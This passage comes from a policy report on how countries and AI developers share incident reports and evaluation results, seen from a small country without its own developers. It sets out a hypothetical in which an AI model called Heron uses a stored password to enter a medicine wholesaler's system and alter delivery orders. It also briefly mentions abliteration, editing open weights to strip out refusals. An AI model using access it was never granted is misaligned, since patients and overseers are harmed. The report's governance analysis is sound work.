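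Under the G7's Hiroshima Process, developers voluntarily report how they identify and reduce risks. *Inside AI risk management*, an OECD blog post, begins a series on the reports submitted under version 2.0 of the reporting framework. An official could use these reports to judge a developer's general practices before signing a contract, but not to find out what Heron did on a particular day.

The network of government institutes dates from 2024, and its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Its name used to include "AI Safety Institutes" but now emphasises measurement, and Britain is its coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In Seoul in July 2026, members discussed the network's first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers choosing tests,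 drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping logs (AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). This guidance would help with a lighter or joint review because officials could compare results from different countries.

The developers have gone further in sharing information with each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to share safety information in confidence. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot. In 2026 the forum was still exploring how to share with governments, so for now a rival company may learn of a dangerous flaw in a model before the government of a country whose hospitals use it.

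### What governments have promised each other

In September 2026 the leaders of about 20 countries, including Kenya, Moldova and South Africa, called for shared reporting of serious incidents and for countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Two days later the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked a UN Security Council meeting for a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting mechanism (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

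Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most practical proposal on 28 October, a pilot in which interested countries would agree on categories of incident and then test a secure way to exchange reports. Wong wanted to include near misses that users encounter, because most knowledge of frontier safety comes from developers (AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026)). This suits countries without developers well, because they would have something to contribute. But the meeting's hosts, Finland and Norway, set no timetable and didn't say they had accepted the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

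On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It commits them to information sharing and early warning, but only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The signatories include Sierra Leone, Bahrain, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China.

The United States has separately proposed to China a system for reporting AI incidents that could affect national security (SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026)). The two presidents' September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026)). Even if the system is set up, other countries will hear only what the US or Chinese government decides to pass on.

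### One incident, seen from a small country

Suppose Heron's American developer has signed the EU code. On 3 May 2027, the developer discovers that Heron, while working for a Dutch logistics company, used a stored password to enter a medicine wholesaler's system and changed delivery orders. The wholesaler also supplies hospitals in a small non-EU country whose health ministry uses Heron. If the incident counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer must report it to the AI Office by 8 May.

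| Who could tell the small country | Under what agreement | What it could learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | A 72-hour notice clause in the ministry's contract | Which version of Heron was involved and what to switch off | By 9 a.m. on Thursday 6 May |
| The wholesaler | Its supply contracts | Which orders Heron changed | Once it has checked them |
| The Dutch cyber emergency team | Existing cooperation between national teams | Signs to look for in hospital logs | Once it knows of the attack |
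| The AI Office | A confidentiality arrangement under Article 78 | The chain of events and, later, the root causes | After 8 May, if the Office agrees to share |
| The AI Office | No arrangement | A general warning without trade secrets | If and when the Office issues one |

Under the contract, the ministry could learn of an incident two days before the AI Office's deadline. In the first week, it mostly needs to know whether to turn Heron off and which deliveries to check. The developer and the wholesaler can tell it that without a treaty.

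The AI Office becomes more useful later, when its file should explain why Heron changed the orders and whether the repair worked. The ministry could compare that explanation with what the developer told the ministry directly. But it would need a confidentiality arrangement to see the file, and officials can't negotiate one in the middle of an emergency. They would also need a law that lets them keep the report secret, since the EU could hardly share it with a country whose courts might order its release.

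If the ministry had no contract or arrangement, it might learn of the incident from a newspaper or from a hospital that received the wrong drugs.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these tools rely on the developer still being able to do something about the fault. Once a developer has published a model's weights, releasing a corrected version doesn't change the copies people already have. Because open weights also make it harder for developers to observe incidents, Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to cover everyone who supplies or uses a model.

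A country gains little by threatening to close its market to a developer that gives its model away, because that developer may earn nothing there. A safety case for such a model is also much harder to write, because the developer can't rely on its own monitors or on cutting off a dangerous user. Users can retrain the model or edit its weights to remove its refusals, a technique called abliteration. In practice, the developer has to argue that the model couldn't cause serious harm even after someone had done this. The companies that signed the Paris declaration acknowledged the risk of abliteration but didn't commit to any specific safeguard against it. Their promise to be able to shut models down covers only operations within their control.

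Open-weight models do have advantages for a country without developers. Its experts can test them for as long as they like without anybody's permission, and can improve how they perform in the local language. A foreign government can't easily take away a copy that is already running on a local computer, which may matter a lot to a country worried about another directive like the one in June.

The country then has to organise its own repairs, much as it does for old software with known security holes. It could require hospitals, banks and power companies to register the open models they use, so a regulator can tell them when to replace or disconnect one. It could also ask the sites that host models to remove or label a faulty version, which would slow new downloads but would not affect existing copies.

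Registration would still miss many users. If 60% of the organisations running a faulty model had registered it, and 80% of those acted on a warning, 48% of all the organisations running it would fix the problem. Someone using the model to commit crimes would neither register it nor act on a warning. The country's only protection against that person would be its ordinary police and cyber defences, and hospitals that can keep working when their computers fail.
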